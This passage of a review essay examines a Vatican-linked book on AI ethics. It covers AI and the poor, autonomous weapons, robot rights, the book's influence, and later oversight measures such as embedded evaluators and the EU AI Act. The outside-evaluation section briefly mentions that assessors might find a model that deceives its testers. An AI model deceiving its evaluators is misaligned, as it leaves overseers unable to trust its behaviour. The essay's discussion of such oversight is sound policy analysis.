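He is right about legal status. Archer herself suspects that a proposal in the European Parliament to make advanced robots "electronic persons" was meant to protect designers from liability, which has nothing to do with souls or experience. Moral status is different, because if a machine could suffer, hurting it would be wrong whatever the legislature had chosen. Bryson's advice avoids the problem only if engineers can tell which machines could suffer, and the chapters on consciousness give little reason to think they can.

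### Will AI help the poor?

von Braun and Baumüller complain that robot rights get too much attention compared with poverty. The book bears them out to some extent. Archer ends with a list of rights that discussions of robots leave out, including passports, marriage and membership of a church, while only one of the 22 chapters has the poor as its main subject. People can of course study both. But nobody doubts that poor people can suffer, which is a good reason to put them first.

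Their own chapter offers a framework for tracing how AI might affect poor households through health, education, public services, work, small businesses and farms, and political voice. AI could help or harm them in each of these areas. In health, for example, the German charity Welthungerhilfe developed a phone app that scans a child with an infrared camera and uses machine learning to estimate body measurements. Weighing and measuring children by hand is slow, costly and often inaccurate. If the app works, a health worker can examine more children, spot malnutrition earlier and get food or treatment to those who need it.

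The same route can fail at every step. Poor people who rarely see a doctor leave few medical records, so a program may learn mostly from richer patients and make more mistakes with poorer ones. A family may not trust the result unless a trained person explains it. And a correct diagnosis does little good if there is no treatment nearby. Nine in ten people in low- and middle-income countries, for example, lacked safe, affordable surgical care, and the poorest countries had only 6 per cent of the world's 313 million annual operations. Robots might one day operate remotely, but that would require 5G networks in places that still struggle to get 3G.

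Later research supports the worry about data. In the University of Michigan's *When AI Meets Poverty*, the computer scientist Rada Mihalcea reports that models linking pictures with words, such as CLIP, do worse on images from lower-income settings.

On work, von Braun and Baumüller start from a model the economist Arthur Lewis published in 1954. In it, a poor country has far more rural workers than its farms need, so new factories can hire them at wages only a little above subsistence. As industry grows, the surplus eventually runs out and wages rise. If robots can do the factory work, employers have a second supply of labour that may never run out, so wages may never rise. But von Braun and Baumüller also note that lower costs can lead to more hiring, which the editors mention too, and that output may rise across the whole economy. The net effect depends on which jobs disappear and who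 can do the new ones, and the poor often start with the least education.

Von Braun and Baumüller come closest to disagreeing with another contributor, Pasquale, over credit. In 2017 only 5 per cent of adults in rural sub-Saharan Africa had a loan from a formal lender. The Kenyan company Apollo Agriculture uses satellite images and information from field agents to judge which farmers can repay. Von Braun and Baumüller see promise in this but acknowledge the danger of predatory lending. Pasquale is warier of such services, but the difference is mainly one of emphasis. Whether a farmer gains will depend on the interest rate, what happens after a bad harvest, and whether anyone can challenge a wrong score, and von Braun and Baumüller's chapter has no data on these.

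AI and robotics could also strengthen or weaken people's political voice. Automatic translation can help people follow an election, but workers whom machines can replace have less bargaining power.

Most of the evidence in the chapter consists of pilot projects, company products and economic models. The app's test in India was "promising", for instance, but von Braun and Baumüller give no figures for children treated or lives saved. They are open about how little is known. Von Braun's working paper behind the chapter, *AI and Robotics Implications for the Poor* (2019), used a thought experiment to compare the future of the poor with and without AI because research on the question was scarce, and concluded that empirical scenarios and modelling were still needed. The framework is therefore useful as a list of what to measure rather than as a forecast.

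### May a machine choose human targets?

Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse begin with a prominent argument for lethal autonomous weapon systems. Soldiers under fire feel fear and rage, which lead some to kill prisoners or civilians. A machine feels neither, and because it doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life, it could wait until it was sure of its target.

This is a serious argument, because those crimes are real. But calmness removes only one cause of wrongful killing. A calm machine can still mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle, and every copy of its software can repeat the mistake. Some massacres are also ordered in cold blood, and an obedient machine would carry out an order that a soldier might refuse. The case for such weapons therefore depends on how they perform in real fighting compared with trained soldiers.

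Reichberg and Syse report the objection that good moral judgement needs emotion. Pity may stop a soldier from shooting a terrified teenager whom the rules of war would allow him to kill. Archer unintentionally replies to this when she argues that emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for caring, and points out that we want judges to decide on evidence. But a courtroom is a poor model for a battlefield, where a soldier has seconds rather than months to decide, doesn't hear both sides, and may have only a feeling that something is wrong. The objection is strongest in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Still, soldiers feel rage as well as pity, and human emotion might on balance cause more deaths than it prevents.

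Another objection is that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. But landmines and long-range shells already kill people whom nobody has looked at, and the victim dies whether the killer is a careful machine or a careless pilot. Killing by machine does seem different in that no person ever decided that this particular human being should die, so nobody had the chance to show mercy, which is a real loss. However, if the machines killed far fewer civilians, a defender of this objection would have to explain why dignity mattered more than the lives saved.

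The last objection, about honour, is that soldiers are permitted to kill one another partly because they share the risk, and an army that sends robots no longer shares it. This is the weakest of the three as an argument against autonomy, because it applies just as much to a drone steered by a pilot on another continent and no longer applies if both sides send robots. Commanders also have a duty not to waste their own soldiers' lives. The editors raise a better objection, which is that they fear wars will become easier to start because leaders would risk none of their own people.

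Reichberg and Syse think that teaming people with AI raises moral problems of its own. Even if a machine only recommends targets, an officer who has seen it be right a hundred times and has ten seconds to decide may approve the next recommendation without thinking. They find virtue ethics valuable here because it focuses on the habits the work creates. Soldiers develop courage and practical judgement through practice, and may lose both if they leave the hard decisions to software.

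The virtue ethics argument adds to the editors' rule against unsupervised weapons, because supervision does little good if the supervisor has lost the habit of judging. It also suggests practical steps, such as exercises in which officers have to catch the machine's occasional mistakes. But virtue ethics does not determine how many targets one person can responsibly check in an hour, or who should answer for a wrongful death when the officer and the software both failed. An army would need firm rules on both questions, however good its officers were.

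## Who reviewed and cited the book, and how have its proposals fared?

Russell A. Newman, of Emerson College and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, reviewed the book in October 2021, eight months after it came out. The review appeared in *The Political Economy of Communication*, a journal about power and ownership in the media. It is the only review that is easy to find, though there may be others.

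### Citations

Citation counts would be a poor guide to the book's influence, because several contributors, including von Braun and Lee, had already published versions of their arguments elsewhere. Scholars who want to cite Dehaene, Lau and Kouider on consciousness can cite the original 2017 article in *Science* instead of the book. Schwitzgebel's discussion of conscious cars shows that the article still gets attention, but it doesn't show that the Vatican conference contributed to that attention. A count for the book alone would miss readers of the earlier versions, and a count for all versions would credit the book with attention it did not attract.

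Springer also lets readers download each chapter separately, so a neuroscientist who cites the chapter on consciousness may never have seen the editors' proposal on taxing robots. A work that tests or disputes one of the book's claims, such as an estimate of how many jobs the editors' tax reform would save, would be better evidence of influence.

### The Vatican's own documents

The Vatican is a natural place to look for any influence the book had. *Antiqua et Nova*, a long Vatican document on how AI differs from human intelligence and how people should use AI, covers many of the same topics as the book, including work, education, surveillance, war and whether machines can think. Two departments of the Holy See, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued it in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, so it has an official standing that the academies' publications lack.

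At least 208 of the document's 215 notes don't cite the book, its editors or its other chapter authors. They often cite Francis, but for other writings and speeches, not for his message in the book. They twice recommend another book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by a research group at the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. One note refers to a speech Francis gave to PAS in September 2024. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, also cites him often in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), again for writings other than his message in the book.

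Some of the wording in *Antiqua et Nova* resembles the book's. For example, both place AI at the heart of an "epochal change". But *Antiqua et Nova* cites that phrase to an address Francis wrote in February 2020 for the Pontifical Academy for Life, a separate Vatican academy concerned with bioethics.

Francis's line about inequality in the book also has an earlier source. Pugeda (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Reflections from the Catholic Church*, quotes a September 2019 speech in which Francis said that technology which made inequalities worse "would not be true and real progress". *Antiqua et Nova* also cites that speech. Francis repeating himself is therefore enough to explain the similarities.

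Similar arguments don't establish that the Vatican document borrowed from the book either. The document rejects functionalism, as Gabriel does, and says human intelligence grows through a body, emotions and relationships, which is close to Singer's view of upbringing. But it bases these claims largely on Aquinas, the Bible and Church teaching, all much older than the book. It also denies that AI can currently form "authentic relationships", which is hard to reconcile with Archer's story of Homer and Ali, but it doesn't mention Archer, so there is equally little reason to call this a reply to her.

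Pugeda's survey doesn't mention the May 2019 conference either, and it doesn't mention the book. Pugeda, who teaches theology at Ateneo de Manila University, published it in December 2021, ten months after the book. It covers three events in Rome: the PAS workshop of 2016, a conference on the common good in the digital age in September 2019, and the Pontifical Academy for Life's workshop on algorithms in February 2020. It also covers two documents by COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the European Union. In a footnote, Pugeda names another workshop, on the ethics of robots, that he left out for brevity.

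Pugeda submitted the article in April 2021, so he may not have come across a book published that February. That doesn't explain why the article doesn't mention the conference, which had taken place almost two years earlier. One possible reason is that the February 2020 workshop produced the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and a pledge with Microsoft's name on it makes news more easily than an academic collection does. The Rome Call is a four-page text with six principles, including transparency, inclusion and reliability. Its first signatories were the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government ministry.

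Pugeda's survey also shows what happened to the European Parliament's proposal to make advanced robots "electronic persons", which Archer and Schröder discuss. COMECE objected in January 2019 that a company can be a legal person only because human beings are behind it. It argued that a legal person must be able to bear responsibility, which requires a freedom that robots lack. It also opposed making the liability rules for robots resemble those for animals, because that would be a step towards treating robots as living things. By June 2020 it had welcomed the decision to drop legal personality for robots. The legislative proposal had therefore lapsed before the book came out, though the philosophical question remained open.

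### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text. This is real progress after 13 years of discussion, and more than Kane's account of the deadlocked talks gave readers reason to expect.

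Still, the governments have agreed only to write rules. They have not accepted the editors' principle that nobody should deploy a weapon that works unsupervised, and they left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

A nonbinding text could do some good if it settled details the editors left vague, such as how much time an operator must have to call off an attack, or how many weapons one person may supervise at once. Armies could put such limits into their manuals, and allies could refuse to fight alongside forces that ignored them. But a state that exceeded the limits would not violate a treaty, so anyone who wanted to punish it would have to rely on the existing laws of war, under which it is already hard to say who is to blame when a machine picks the wrong target.

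There is no evidence that the book contributed to the Geneva decision. The talks began before the 2016 workshop, and other Catholic bodies were already campaigning on the subject, sometimes for stronger measures. According to Pugeda, in June 2020 COMECE called for a ban on fully autonomous armed systems "without human supervision for their critical functions" and for the EU to work towards negotiations on a binding treaty, which is firmer than the agreement the editors proposed.

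In April 2024 the Holy See's mission also told the UN Disarmament Commission that lethal autonomous weapon systems "can never be morally responsible subjects" able to comply with the laws of war. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes this statement in a note. If Catholic arguments did affect any government's position, they more likely did so through diplomatic statements like this one than through a book.

### Outside evaluation

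Von Braun and colleagues suggested civil boards. The closest development came in late 2026, when two leading AI companies gave independent assessors access.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, now have access to the company similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

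OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such access is very valuable. People who work inside a company can follow a problem from the first worrying test result to the decision about what to do, and can notice when daily practice differs from written policy. A board that met a few times a year would depend on what the company chose to show it. The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, though, because examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot turn them away. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and negotiated the terms, so either company could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

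The assessors also do a different job from the one the editors intended for civil boards. They specialise in how AI systems behave and fail, and these arrangements give no role to users and educators, whose views Francis wanted such bodies to express. An assessor might discover that a model deceives its testers, but a teacher could better judge whether it was making pupils lazy. The editors also wanted civilian scrutiny of armed forces, which agreements with two companies don't provide and which military secrecy makes much harder to achieve.

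### Tests before release

Lawmakers have gone further on testing than on either of the other proposals. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires something close to the release tests the editors proposed, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A company must test such a system before selling it, against measures fixed in advance, and must check its data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

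For most of these uses, the company does the assessment itself, so the safeguard depends heavily on the company's honesty and on later inspections. Under the original Act, these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind popular chatbots. Since August 2025, their developers have had to evaluate them for serious risks, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to finish this work before release. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits developers who sign it to a full risk assessment before release. The Act also lets the Commission fine developers and have a dangerous model restricted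 or withdrawn. That partly answers a question the editors left open about who could stop a company from releasing an unsafe product.

California took a lighter approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), which took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model (one trained with an exceptional amount of computing power), it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law mainly addresses disasters, such as a model helping someone to kill more than fifty people with a biological weapon. Unlike the editors' proposal, it doesn't require tests for racial prejudice.

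California's law also sets no pass mark, so it falls well short of the editors' requirement that software pass a test. The developer must write and publish its own safety framework, and the state can fine a company that fails to follow its framework. But a developer could follow a weak framework and still release a risky model. Publication lets outsiders see how weak the framework is, which they could not do if the company tested in private.

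Neither law is as broad as the editors' wording, which would cover all new AI software. The narrower scope seems sensible, since requiring an ethics test for every spelling checker would cost a lot and protect hardly anyone. The harder cases are ordinary products that become risky in use, such as a general chatbot that a lonely teenager treats as a therapist. A test before release may miss these risks because the developer doesn't yet know who will use the product or how.

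The book probably didn't prompt the EU's rules, because the Commission began a public consultation on its plans in February 2020, a year before the book came out. Those plans already included checking high-risk systems before they reached the market. Pugeda records that the consultation drew 1,215 responses from citizens, businesses, academics and others, and that COMECE sent a seven-page contribution. The Commission published its draft law in April 2021, two months after the book came out.
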